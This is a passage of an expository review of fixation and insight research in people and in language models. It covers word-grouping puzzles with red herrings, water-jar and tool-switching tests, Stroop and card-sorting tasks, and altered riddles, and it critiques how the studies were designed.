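People who solve a problem by restructuring it may not feel the solution coming. In 1987 Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe asked people to rate every 15 seconds how close they felt to a solution. The ratings rose fairly steadily on routine problems such as algebra, but stayed almost flat on insight problems until just before the answer. People could also predict which algebra problems they would solve, but not which insight problems.

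These ratings show what solving feels like, but they do not settle how it works. Someone searching for a line through the nine dots may eliminate many bad options without feeling any closer. Chronicle and colleagues also point out that some researchers define insight problems by their flat ratings, which makes it true by definition that insight problems have them.

An earlier study by Metcalfe found that on insight problems, a growing sense of being close often came before a wrong answer, probably because moving toward a tempting wrong answer feels like progress. People who feel very close to solving such a problem therefore have good reason to check their answer, and those who are stuck have little reason to give up just because they feel no closer.

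Nasvytis and Fan looked for signs of a coming solution in what people said while they worked. On problems before their first success, people spoke for four to six percentage points less of the time than on the first problem they solved, and they suggested about two more distinct moves per problem. A program given only the wording identified the stage correctly 64% of the time for people whose problems were all of one kind and 75% of the time for the others, compared with 50% for guessing.

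People suggested fewer moves in successful attempts, which the researchers interpret as a narrower search. However, failed attempts always lasted the full four minutes, so people had more time to suggest moves in them. The comparison also includes what people said after they had the key idea, so the recordings do not show that their speech changed beforehand. People almost never commented on the kind of problem they were facing until they had solved one. Such comments then rose from 0.3% to 2.1% of what they said, but only when the same kind of problem kept coming back.

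### Breaks and forgetting

People often say that an answer came to them after they put a problem aside. Psychologists call this *incubation*. They test it by comparing people who work on a problem in two sessions with people who work for the same total time without a break.

Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod combined the results of 117 such studies in 2009. On average, a break improved performance by 0.29 standard deviations. This is a fairly small effect, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to ahead of about 61% of it. Breaks helped more when people had worked on the problem for longer beforehand. They also helped more on open-ended tasks, such as listing uses for an object, than on word puzzles or visual puzzles with one right answer. A demanding task during the break reduced the benefit, and for word puzzles an easy task was better than rest.

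Some direct evidence supports Smith's forgetting account, which says that a break helps because the wrong idea fades. In 1989 Smith and Blankenship gave people picture-and-word puzzles with misleading clues. After a break, people solved more of the puzzles they had failed and remembered fewer of the misleading clues. The forgetting and the improvement occurred together, but this doesn't show that one caused the other.

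The account only partly explains Sio and Ormerod's results. It can explain why an easy task beats rest, since people at rest may go on thinking about the problem and so keep the wrong idea in mind. It can also explain why breaks help more after longer work, because the wrong idea has had more time to take hold. But a demanding task should be the best distraction, and it helped less than an easy one. It also isn't obvious why breaks should help most on open-ended tasks, which have no single right answer for a lure to block. Some of the benefit may come from thinking that continues in the background, or from feeling rested.

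Knoblich and colleagues also object that if people could escape a wrong idea only by forgetting it, they should need a pause or an outside prompt. In the matchstick experiments, the display did not change and the clock kept running, yet many people got stuck and then found the answer. Their attention may have wandered during the five minutes, giving them a chance to forget, but forgetting alone does not explain why they got stuck so much longer on III = III + III than on VI = VII + I.

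The benefits of forgetting may be hard to get on demand. Sergeyuk, Titov and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving*, tested 39 programmers who habitually wrote certain pieces of code inefficiently, although they knew the better way. Between two sets of tasks, some saw the colours of their editor change, while others saw the change and were also told to forget the earlier tasks and solutions. Neither treatment got them to switch, and they rated the help at 0.97 on average on a scale from 0 to 5. Similar methods had worked in earlier experiments with simpler puzzles, but those habits were often only minutes old. The programmers had used Python, the study's programming language, for about two years on average, and their usual code still gave the right result, so nothing forced them to reconsider it.

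### False insight

People tend to trust an answer that comes to them suddenly, and they are usually right to. Carola Salvi and colleagues reported in 2016 that, on four kinds of puzzle, solutions that came with a feeling of insight were correct more often than solutions worked out step by step. But wrong answers can also come with that feeling.

In 2022, Hilary Grimmer, Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues produced such false insights in two experiments with 300 people in all. Participants first read words on a common theme and then solved anagrams. Some anagrams looked like a word that fitted the theme but were scrambled versions of another word. For example, someone who has just read *lion*, *tiger* and *leopard* might see the letters PANTER and immediately think of *panther*, but there is no H, and the letters can be rearranged to spell *parent*.

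People often had an "aha" feeling about the wrong word, although it was weaker on average than the feeling they had about right answers. In the second experiment, the recently read words and the visual resemblance together produced false insights. A lure can therefore block a better answer and also make people feel they have already found it, so they have no reason to keep looking.

An "aha" feeling about one answer can also make people more confident in something else. Laukkonen and colleagues (2020) showed 300 people true and false factual claims, each with one word scrambled. People rated a claim as more likely to be true after unscrambling the word, especially if doing so gave them an "aha" feeling (an effect of 0.63 standard deviations). Solving an anagram is no evidence for the claim that contains it, so people seem to have mistaken their satisfaction with solving the anagram for confidence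 in the claim.

### What warnings can do

Luchins's warning "Don't be blind" helped many of the schoolchildren, although it did not tell them what to look out for. A more specific warning can work better. In Chrysikou and Weisberg's design study, students who saw a flawed example and were told to avoid its faults copied those faults much less than students who saw the example without that instruction.

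The nine-dot problem shows why even a specific warning may fail. People told that they can leave the square know which assumption to drop, but they still have to find the right four lines among the many now possible. The design students had an easier task, because any cup without the fault would do. A warning seems to help most when people can easily find a good alternative to the wrong idea.

False insights are harder to prevent. In 2023 Grimmer and colleagues repeated the anagram task with 255 people. A simple warning that some anagrams were misleading did not reduce false insights, and a detailed explanation of how the trick worked reduced them only slightly. Knowing about the trick apparently doesn't stop *panther* from coming to mind or feeling right, so a solver who wants to be sure has to check the word against the letters.

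## Word-grouping puzzles with planted red herrings

Someone solving *ship, outer, crawl* can safely ignore the misleading word *ocean* printed beside it. But in the walls from *Only Connect*, the misleading words are part of the solution, so the player has to find the right place for each one. Alavi Naeini and colleagues used these walls for an early test of fixation in language models.

### How the puzzles work

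There is only one correct way to sort a wall's 16 words into four groups, but several words seem to fit more than one group. In the wall with *Churchill*, *Marx* and *Castro*, one group is apples (*Gala, Honeygold, Jonathan, Jazz*), another is animals from advertisements (*Orlov, Churchill, Digby, Tony*), and a third is gay villages (*Canal Street, Castro, Chelsea, Darlinghurst*). The other four, *Burns, Marx, Clarke* and *Bender*, are probably cigar smokers: the comedians George Burns and Groucho Marx, the British politician Ken Clarke, and the robot in the cartoon *Futurama*.

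Winston Churchill and Fidel Castro were also famous cigar smokers, so a player who thinks of cigars has six names for a group of four. The player can only tell which two to leave out by looking at the other groups. Churchill is also a dog in a British insurer's advertisements, and Castro is a gay village in San Francisco. Without them, the groups of advertising animals and gay villages would have only three members each.

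The *New York Times* has published a similar daily puzzle, *Connections*, since June 2023. *Connecting the Dots* (Samadarshi, Mustafa and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of red herring in the puzzle. Sometimes a real group seems to have more than four members, as with the cigar smokers. Sometimes a few words suggest a group that does not exist, as when *Churchill*, *Marx* and *Castro* suggest historical figures.

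A false group can even look complete. *LLMs as Method Actors* (2024) gives the example of a puzzle with *Boo-Boo*, *Yogi*, *Mickey* and *Daisy*, all cartoon characters. In the solution, *Yogi* and *Mickey* belong with *Lou* and *Babe* as first names of New York Yankees baseball legends. A player who picks the cartoon characters has four words that fit together, and may discover the mistake only when the other 12 don't form three groups.

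### GPT-4 in 2023

Alavi Naeini and colleagues presented their study at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. They collected 618 walls from 15 series of the show and watched every episode to record how the contestants did. They used 494 of the walls for the test.

GPT-4 solved between 3 and 7 of these walls, depending on how many solved examples the prompt contained, while the contestants solved 285. The ratio is smaller for single groups, where GPT-4 found at most 272 of the 1,976 and the contestants found 1,405.

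To test whether red herrings were responsible, the researchers built two further sets of 494 walls. In the first set, each wall kept one group from an original wall and took the other three from three different walls. In the second, they made new groups of synonyms, such as *gibe, shaft, jibe, barb*, from WordNet, a database that works like a dictionary and thesaurus.

The table shows the number of walls solved, with the number of correct groups in brackets. FastText, a much simpler program than a language model, represents each word as a list of numbers. Words that people use in similar ways get similar numbers, and the researchers grouped the words whose numbers were closest.

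| | Original walls | Shuffled groups | Synonym groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 6 (239) | 59 (595) | 471 (1,926) |
| GPT-4, three examples | 5 (272) | 62 (649) | 279 (1,537) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, no examples | 0 (114) | 5 (274) | 337 (1,522) |
| FastText | 0 (80) | 13 (236) | 195 (1,173) |

GPT-4's rise from 6 walls to 471 is weaker evidence for the effect of red herrings than its size suggests, because most of it comes from the synonym groups, which differ from the originals in too many other ways. They contain no British trivia or wordplay, and nearly all of them use the same kind of link, so the solver knows what to look for. FastText solved none of the original walls but 195 of these, which suggests that they are easy. The scores also depended heavily on the prompt. Adding three solved examples cut GPT-4's score from 471 to 279, and red herrings can hardly explain that drop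 because these walls were built to have none.

The rise from 6 to 59 is better evidence, because shuffling changes which groups share a wall but keeps each group intact. A player still has to know that Darlinghurst is a gay village, but Castro is no longer likely to share a wall with four cigar smokers. GPT-4 found 12% of the groups in the original walls and 30% in the shuffled ones. So the other groups on the wall made a real difference to its performance, even though the knowledge required stayed much the same.

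However, the same comparison suggests that red herrings were not GPT-4's main problem. After the shuffle removed the deliberate overlaps, GPT-4 still found only 30% of the groups, while the contestants had found 71% with the red herrings in place. The shuffle closed only about a third of the gap. Even that probably overstates how much of the gap the red herrings explain, because the contestants never tried the shuffled walls and would presumably have done better on them too.

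It is also doubtful that fixation explains much of the improvement. FastText, which only compares words for similarity, found almost three times as many groups after the shuffle, a larger proportional gain than GPT-4's. It cannot fixate, because it never forms a first idea to hold on to. Overlapping groups make sorting harder for any method that relies on similarity, so a model could do worse on the original walls without fixating.

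A closer match would replace only *Churchill*, using an advertising animal that has no famous namesake, and keep the other 15 words. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) comes nearer to this design, using questions from a graduate economics exam with and without a red herring. Models gave far fewer correct answers with the red herring. But they explained their answers almost as often with it as without it (92.4% against 93.2%), and the share of answers that followed from the stated reasoning was also similar (84.6% against 85.9%). The red herring had changed the reasoning, so a reader could not spot the errors by looking for gaps or contradictions. This is good evidence that a red herring can cause errors, but a model that follows one once is not necessarily fixated on it.

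### Did the wrong answers go to the lures?

If red herrings caused the errors on the walls, the wrong groups should often be the ones the puzzle-setter planted. Alavi Naeini and colleagues give some examples, mostly from programs simpler than GPT-4. One program placed *Rembrandt* near the Dutch painters, when it belonged with brands of toothpaste. Another attached *Shop* to *Photo*, when the wall used it as British slang for "betray". The researchers did not count how many of GPT-4's wrong groups matched a red herring.

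The studies of *Connections* leave the same gap. In one puzzle that Samadarshi and colleagues reproduce, *Likes*, *Insults*, *Apartment* and *Shovels* belong together because all four are possible meanings of "digs", but *Likes* and *Insults* also seem to fit with *Followers* and *Shares* as things people find on social media. The researchers report that models were misled by red herrings like this, especially when the words were loosely associated, but they give examples without counting how often this happened.

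*NYT-Connections* (Loredo Lopez, McDonald and Emami, 2024) provides some indirect evidence by comparing six language models with a simple program that picks the most obvious-looking groups. With several attempts per puzzle, the program found 13% of the groups, while the language models found between 24% and 45%. The models were therefore not just choosing the most similar words each time. But the program used a fairly small model to judge similarity, so the groups it picked may not have been the ones most likely to mislead a person or a larger model.

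It would not be difficult to count properly how often a model groups the lure words together. If a player sorted 16 words at random, any three particular words would land in the same group about 3% of the time. If a model put *Churchill*, *Marx* and *Castro* together in half of its attempts, but grouped three equally well-known names much less often on a wall without that overlap, the lure would be the obvious explanation. Researchers could then compare weak lures with strong ones, which none of these studies did.

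It is also unclear how often GPT-4 had the knowledge it needed. In a second task, the researchers gave it walls that were already sorted correctly and asked it to name the links. Its answers scored between 41% and 45% on measures of similarity to the official wording, while contestants named about 80% of the links correctly. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a reasonable answer in different words could lose marks. For example, "Bridges in London" scored at most 40% when the official answer was "Thames bridges". Still, GPT-4 seems to have missed many links even when it was shown the right four words together, so it didn't need a red herring to fail in those cases.

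Samadarshi and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Connections*. They sorted the groups by the knowledge each required, and five models from 2024 did best on groups based on word meanings, such as synonyms. The models did worse on groups that combined meaning with word form, such as *Book, Gram, In, Tube*, which are the endings of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and YouTube. These groups are hard for people too, so the pattern may reflect general difficulty, but it is another reason not to attribute every failure to red herrings.

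### Was the comparison with contestants fair?

GPT-4 and the contestants played under very different rules. On the show, a team of three has two and a half minutes to solve a wall. The team can guess as often as it likes until it has found two groups, and then has three attempts at the rest. It learns immediately whether a guess is right, and each correct group leaves fewer words to sort. Finding the third group automatically completes the fourth.

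GPT-4 had no time limit, but it got one attempt, no feedback and almost no room to reason before answering. The researchers told it to write out the four groups directly and capped its answer at 144 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is enough for the 16 clues and little else. A person who had to name all four groups on first seeing the wall would probably do badly too.

GPT-4 had no opportunity to reconsider, which matters even more for the question of fixation than for the comparison with people. Its results can show that red herrings attract a quick answer, but not whether it would have kept that answer if it could have tried others.

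The contestants were also unusually good. They are quiz enthusiasts selected by audition, and Alavi Naeini and colleagues call them an expert baseline. They also had an advantage on subjects such as English cricket captains and companions of Doctor Who, although most of those names probably appear in training data drawn from much of the internet.

Two studies of *Connections* put people and models under the same rules. In one, Loredo Lopez and colleagues used 100 puzzles of medium difficulty. With one attempt per puzzle, people solved 39% and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 11%. With extra attempts, people found 56% of the groups and the best model, GPT-4o, found 45%. When the researchers also told players when a guess was one word out, as the newspaper's version does, the human score rose to 61%, while GPT-4o's fell to 34%. GPT-4o seems to have made poor use of a hint that should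 have helped it drop a wrong word. Only three people took part, so the human figures are rough.

Samadarshi and colleagues tested 17 people, again with a single attempt, and found that regular players did much better than novices. The 12 novices averaged 1.37 correct groups per puzzle, slightly fewer than the 1.52 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet found in the same puzzles. The five regular players averaged 3.06, against 1.78 for the model. They fully solved more than 60% of their puzzles, close to the contestants' 58% on the walls, even without second guesses.

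So the different rules probably don't explain most of the gap between GPT-4 and the contestants. Experienced solvers were far ahead of the models of 2023 and 2024 even under equal conditions, but people new to the puzzle were not. Comparing a model only with experts therefore exaggerates how much its failures differed from ordinary human ones.

### Newer models

Models released in 2025 produced very different results. For the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence collected 31 *Connections* puzzles published from May 2025 onwards and ran most models four times on each. The table compares models that had extended reasoning off or at its lowest setting to the same or closely related models using it.

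| Model | Puzzles solved with little or no extended reasoning | Puzzles solved with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% | 24% |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 70% | 51% |

GPT-5's results are the most informative because they show, as the 2023 study could not, that the model had the knowledge to solve these puzzles. It solved almost all of them when it had room to reason, and even the "low" reasoning setting was enough for 89%. Lack of knowledge therefore doesn't explain its failures at the minimal setting. It may have been drawn to the red herrings and needed time to reject them. Or sorting 16 words into four groups may be very hard without trying out combinations, even when there are no red herrings. Running the shuffled walls at both settings would help to separate these explanations.

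Qwen's results show the opposite, so extended reasoning isn't always an advantage. The comparison is imperfect, though. The *FlagEval Findings Report* notes that many models still write very long working in their answers with extended reasoning switched off, at least on another kind of word puzzle.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro then solved 30 of the 31 puzzles in a single run. The team concluded that such puzzles could no longer distinguish between the best models and stopped updating the text part of its tests. In June 2026, The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that tracks AI test results, reported a score of 92.7% for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on a *Connections* leaderboard labelled "Older Models". Leading models now solve nearly all ordinary *Connections* puzzles, and the red herrings rarely stop a model that can reason at length. The walls from *Only Connect* may be harder because of their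 British references, and these scores don't show how current models would do on them.

### Puzzles with published answers

High scores are convincing only if the solutions were not in the model's training data. Fans post the walls and their answers online, and many websites publish each day's *Connections* solution. Alavi Naeini and colleagues thought it unlikely that GPT-4 had learned the walls in training because it did so badly on them, but that argument can't be used for a model that does well. The AI lab Ingram tested GPT-5 on *Only Connect* questions, and Shubham, a blogger, objects that the answers were probably in the model's training data.

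New puzzles are the best safeguard against memorisation. The developer lechmazur, who maintains a public *Connections* leaderboard, also publishes scores for just the newest 100 puzzles. In one version of that list, which used a harder form of the game, OpenAI's o1-pro led with 81.5%. However, a lower score on new puzzles would not prove that a model had memorised the old ones, because the earliest puzzles were easier.

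The FlagEval team chose puzzles that appeared after most of the models it tested had been trained, but some of the puzzles had been online for months before Gemini 3 Pro came out, so that model may have seen them. Memorisation is less likely to explain GPT-5's results, because a model that remembered the solutions should have been able to write them down without much working, and GPT-5 solved only 8% of the puzzles that way.

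A memorised answer can mislead a model on an altered riddle, but on an unaltered wall it hides any weakness to red herrings. A model that has memorised the solution doesn't need to work out whether *Churchill* refers to a dog or a man with a cigar.

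## Habits set by earlier examples and earlier text

Players of a word-grouping puzzle are misled by words they can see from the start, while people solving Luchins's water-jar problems are misled by their earlier success with one method. A series of solved problems fits easily in a model's context, so the experiment should be simple to repeat. However, no replication on the language models of 2026 seems to have been published, and the nearest studies each leave out something important.

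### What a water-jar test of a model needs

The context would start with a series of problems that teaches one method, such as five jar problems that only B − A − 2C solves. A problem with a shortcut would follow. If jars A, B and C hold 31, 66 and 4 and the target is 27, both B − A − 2C (66 − 31 − 8) and A − C (31 − 4) work. Changing jar B from 66 to 70 makes the taught method give 31, while A − C still gives 27. Each test problem should go into its own copy of the conversation, because finding the shortcut once might teach the model to look for it again.

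The model also has to attempt the same problems without the series, because it might choose the wrong method for a jar problem even if nothing had taught it a habit. Most of the models in *SenseMath* (2026), a set of arithmetic tests, could tell 91% to 100% of the time whether a finished solution had used a shortcut, but they judged poorly whether a shortcut suited a new problem.

Accuracy could still drop after the series because the model learned a habit, because the earlier text distracted it, or because it does worse when the context is long. A second series of the same length, in which every problem needs a different method, would help to separate these causes. A habit should produce extra B − A − 2C answers only after the single-method series, whereas distraction and length should lower accuracy after both. Testing the model after neutral filler of the same length would show how much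 of the drop comes from length alone.

The problem on which the taught method fails matters even more for models than for people. Users often put worked examples in a prompt to show the kind of answer they want, so a model that uses the long method on the shortcut problem may only be following the examples. Following the examples doesn't justify using a method that gives the wrong answer.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses water jugs to test planning, with two jugs and no training series. *MemTrapBench* (2026) has a design closer to Luchins's. It calls for 30 to 40 turns in which a complicated method keeps working, followed by a similar-looking problem that suits a much simpler method. But it describes the expected failure as over-engineering, so the complicated method apparently still works on the last problem, and a model that gives a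 long solution might be imitating the earlier turns.

### Worked examples that helped

In January 2025, researchers looked for mental set in GPT-4o and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Worked examples raised the models' accuracy but did not change the number of steps in their solutions. The researchers concluded that the models showed a mental set.

These results do not support that conclusion, because the examples helped. If they had trapped the models in a long method, solutions should have become longer than without examples, or the models should have failed where the method no longer worked. The step counts would look the same whether the models already had a habit from training that was too strong for a few examples to change, or had no such habit and only learned from the examples how to avoid mistakes. Counting steps is also a crude way to detect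 a change of method, since two different methods can take the same number of steps.

### Tools that stop working

The best evidence of a harmful habit comes from agents, models that carry out tasks by calling other programs, known as tools. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents scheduling tasks and three groups of tools that all did the same job. Only one group worked at a time, and calls to the others returned a bare failure message. Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25.

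Ye then split each conversation into three copies. B kept working in the first, A started working again in the second, and C worked for the first time in the third. The table shows how often each model called none of the working tools during the next 25 turns, averaged over 16 runs.

| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0% | 0% | 39% |
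| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6% | 25% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19% | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 13% |

Every model did worst when C took over. The three copies were equally long, so length cannot explain this. As in Luchins's extinction problem, the old method has stopped working and another is available. However, C had not worked in the previous 40 turns, so an agent that had tried it had some reason to think it was broken. The students in Shulman's mazes had a similar reason to ignore the straight path. Ye also warns that some agents may never have settled on one group, in which case their failures are not persistence.

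Ye tested whether it would help to tell the agents to reuse the tool that had last worked and to switch groups after a failure. With that instruction, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro always included a working tool when C was the right group. This shows they were able to switch, so a harmful habit is a plausible explanation for their earlier failures. The instruction hardly helped Gemini, and MiMo got worse, so it is less clear that these two were able to make the better choice.

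GPT-5.5 mostly avoided the problem by calling tools from several groups in the same turn, and it still completed 87% of its tasks after C took over. Trying several groups at once wastes calls, but an agent that keeps trying alternatives is unlikely to get stuck on one.

### When earlier text makes itself more likely

An agent may also repeat an action that has never succeeded. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small models that repeat a tool call just after seeing it fail. The effect grew by 3.33 units when the same call had failed twice, and by 4.03 when it had failed three times, on a logarithmic scale where each unit multiplies the probability by about 2.7. Another repeat was therefore about 28 times as likely after two failures as after one.

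The models persist with a wrong idea, and more so when the lure is stronger, but this is not a mental set in Luchins's sense because it did not develop from earlier success. They seem to repeat the call because its exact wording is in the context. Rewriting the error message made almost no difference, while replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed nearly all of the effect.

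Repetition can also help. *Automatic or Controlled?* (Ren and Wang, 2026) tested whether seeing a word before makes a model better at handling it, an effect called *repetition priming*. The 15 models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Seven were base models, trained only to predict text, and eight were instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow instructions. All the models classified nouns such as *tiger* and *bus* as living or nonliving. Each of 182 nouns came up four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words in between.

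By a word's fourth appearance, all the base models favoured the right answer much more strongly. Their log-odds rose by between 5.04 and 6.89, which multiplies the odds by at least 150. The gap between appearances made no difference. Most instruction-tuned models gained less, and their gains usually shrank as the gap grew. Two of the instruction-tuned models did worse on repeated words. Forty people did a smaller version of the task, and with repetition their response time fell from 648 to 539 milliseconds and their accuracy rose from 92.3% to 97.1%. Their gain in speed also shrank with longer gaps, but repetition never made them worse.

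Much of the base models' gain seems to come from looking up earlier answers. When the researchers replaced those answers with dots, only about 15% of the gain remained. In two base models, they also switched off the ten attention heads (parts of the model that draw on earlier text) most closely linked to the effect. In the base version of Llama 3, this reduced the gain from 6.89 to 2.62, while switching off ten random heads reduced it only to 6.12.

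None of this is fixation, because the earlier answer was still right. Ren and Wang ran the closest thing to an extinction problem. They replaced the answers with the labels A and B, let the models practise, and then swapped the labels. After the swap, three of the seven base models did significantly better on practised words than on new ones, and the other four showed a difference in the same direction. A stuck habit would have made the practised words harder. The instruction-tuned models showed no significant carry-over. So these models reuse earlier text heavily, but they did not get stuck on the old labels.

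### Reading the word instead of the colour

Some habits come from training rather than from the context. The Stroop task, which dates from the 1930s, relies on the habit of reading. People see a colour word such as *red* printed in blue and name the ink colour. They usually answer more slowly than when the word and ink match, but they remain accurate.

Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave this task to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using images of word lists. PNAS Nexus, which published the study, reports in its summary *AI fails classic attention test* that GPT-4o named 91% of mismatched colours correctly in lists of five words, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of 40. Claude's accuracy fell from 76% at 20 words to 24% at 40, according to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*. When lists mixed matching and mismatched words, accuracy on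 the mismatched ones dropped almost to zero.

Length alone does not explain these failures. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, says that accuracy stayed excellent on long lists in which word and ink matched. That is a weak control, because a model could get every colour right by reading the words and ignoring the ink. Rows of X's are a better control, since they have a colour but no word to read. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Patel as saying that accuracy on these was nearly perfect. The models could name colours, but they failed when a word competed with the ink in a long list.

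In the long lists, a model's own mistakes may create a second habit. Once it has read out one word instead of naming its colour, that answer is in its context and may make it more likely to read the next word too. Researchers could test this by supplying correct answers for the first 20 words and checking whether the model then names the remaining colours.

Patel and colleagues see the results as evidence of a basic limit in how such models control attention. TechRadar reports that a small follow-up in September 2025 found only slight improvement in GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But GPT-5 did the task perfectly in its extended reasoning mode by writing and running code. Patel objects that using code avoids the conflict that the Stroop task is meant to measure. That is a fair point about attention, but a model that finds another way to the right answer is not showing fixation.

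Other versions of the task suggest that model size and question wording matter a great deal. In *CogBattery* (2026), which uses text instead of images, models answered with the written word on 37.6% of mismatched trials, compared with 4.2% for people. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the gap was only about 9 percentage points, and only four of the nine showed it.

*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports interference with images of single words, so the lists were not needed to produce it. Only one model, LLaVA, named the ink colour more often than the word, and it did so on 54.4% of mismatched images. But the question was "What color is the word in this image?", which could also mean the colour that the word names. Some answers that gave the word may therefore be reasonable readings of an unclear question, and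 another model's errors depended strongly on how the researchers phrased it.

Stronger habits also appear to do more harm. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) gave familiar words new meanings and measured how much the ordinary meanings interfered. Across 11 models, interference increased by about 0.09 units for each extra unit of a model's preference for the ordinary meaning, on the same logarithmic scale as before. The increase was small, but it is what one would expect if the ordinary meaning causes the errors.

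### Good memory, poor rule-following

A model can also fail to adapt because it never learned the first rule properly. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) tested six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. All of them could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, while people usually manage about seven. Repeating 15 digits backwards was harder, with accuracy ranging from 0% to 83%, but people can usually reverse only about five.

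The researchers then gave the six models the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The solver sorts cards by number, shape or colour, and is told only "right" or "wrong" while working out the current rule. After 10 to 15 cards, the rule changes without warning. With instructions like those given to people, the models sorted between 12% and 32% of cards correctly, compared with 77% for healthy adults. Picking one of the three rules at random would give about 33%.

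The errors show that this was not a mental set, because only 2% to 9% of the models' answers followed the previous rule when it no longer applied, compared with 12% for people. Most of the models' other answers fitted neither the old rule nor the new one. Figures for two models suggest that they began to learn a rule and then lost it, even though the feedback was still in the context. Advice on strategy raised the best score to only 52%.

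Models evidently don't always use the right part of the text in their context. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, reports that earlier information disrupts models' recall of newer updates much more than it disrupts people's. This interference could make a model lose track of the current rule even without fixation on an old one.

de Langis and colleagues also tested distraction more directly. In the flanker task, the solver responds to the middle letter of a row and ignores the letters around it. The models were right only 40% to 60% of the time when the surrounding letters called for the opposite response, while people are right at least 93% of the time. The rows were short and no earlier series had taught the models a habit, so neither length nor a mental set is a likely cause.

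Extended reasoning nearly removed this problem. It raised accuracy on the conflicting rows from 47% to 91% in a small Llama model and from 64% to 99% in a Qwen model. It helped much less with card sorting, where a reasoning version of the Llama model scored no more than 30%. The model's reasoning often ran past the 30,000-token limit, and the researchers found cards in it that were not in the test.

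## Familiar riddles with the trick removed or the facts changed

Famous riddles are an easy way to test for lures that come from training. Researchers alter a word or two so that the familiar answer no longer fits. Several groups have tested models this way, and one also gave the altered riddles to people.

### Taking out the trick

In a familiar riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. This is possible because his horse is named Sunday. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes the second Sunday to Monday, which leaves nothing to explain, because Monday is the day after Sunday.

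The researchers collected 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each, keeping the wording and length as close as possible to the original. They gave nine models all 60 riddles, original and altered, ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also tested 100 adults at Princeton University. Each person answered three original riddles and three altered ones on paper, with no time limit.

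Models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People showed the reverse pattern, answering 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions correctly. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that models err by looking for tricks where there are none, while people err by missing real ones.

The explanations support this. The researchers called an explanation *inventive* if it relied on a trick, such as a double meaning, rather than taking the question at face value. On the altered riddles, models gave inventive explanations 49.7% of the time, and people did so 11.6% of the time.

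The researchers also report that 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles were inventive, while 57.6% of people's errors on original riddles were literal. Because these figures come from different riddles, they don't show whose mistakes were more one-sided. A fairer comparison uses only the altered riddles. Models got about 49% of these wrong, and 90.8% of that is an inventive error rate of about 45%. People gave inventive answers 11.6% of the time, so their inventive error rate can't be higher than that.

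### What the models remembered

The models differed widely. The table shows each model's accuracy and the share of the original riddles it could recite almost word for word.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Riddles recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
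| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

The last column comes from a memorisation test in which Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words of an original riddle and asked it to continue the text exactly. All nine models completed the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears", whose answer is an echo. A model could not work out the exact wording from the opening alone, so one that reproduces it must have learned it in training.

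The researchers then scored how closely each model's continuation matched each riddle. When the match was one standard deviation closer, the odds of solving the original were 1.43 times as high, but the odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. For a model with a 50% chance of solving each version, this means a rise to about 59% on the original and a fall to about 43% on the altered version.

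This pattern would fit the remembered answer being a lure, since a stronger lure should cause more fixation. The evidence is only correlational, because nobody varied how well a model knew a riddle. But the analysis accounted for differences in riddle difficulty and overall model ability, so these are unlikely to explain the result.

Remembering a riddle doesn't have to lead to the wrong answer, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could recite the same number of riddles, but Gemini solved 86.0% of the altered versions and Claude solved 34.6%. Gemini also did better than people on both kinds of riddle.

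Models released since then may do even better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, and the best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Most of the remaining errors involved reading pictures, so these scores are weak evidence of how the newest models handle altered riddles.

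### Limits of the comparison with people

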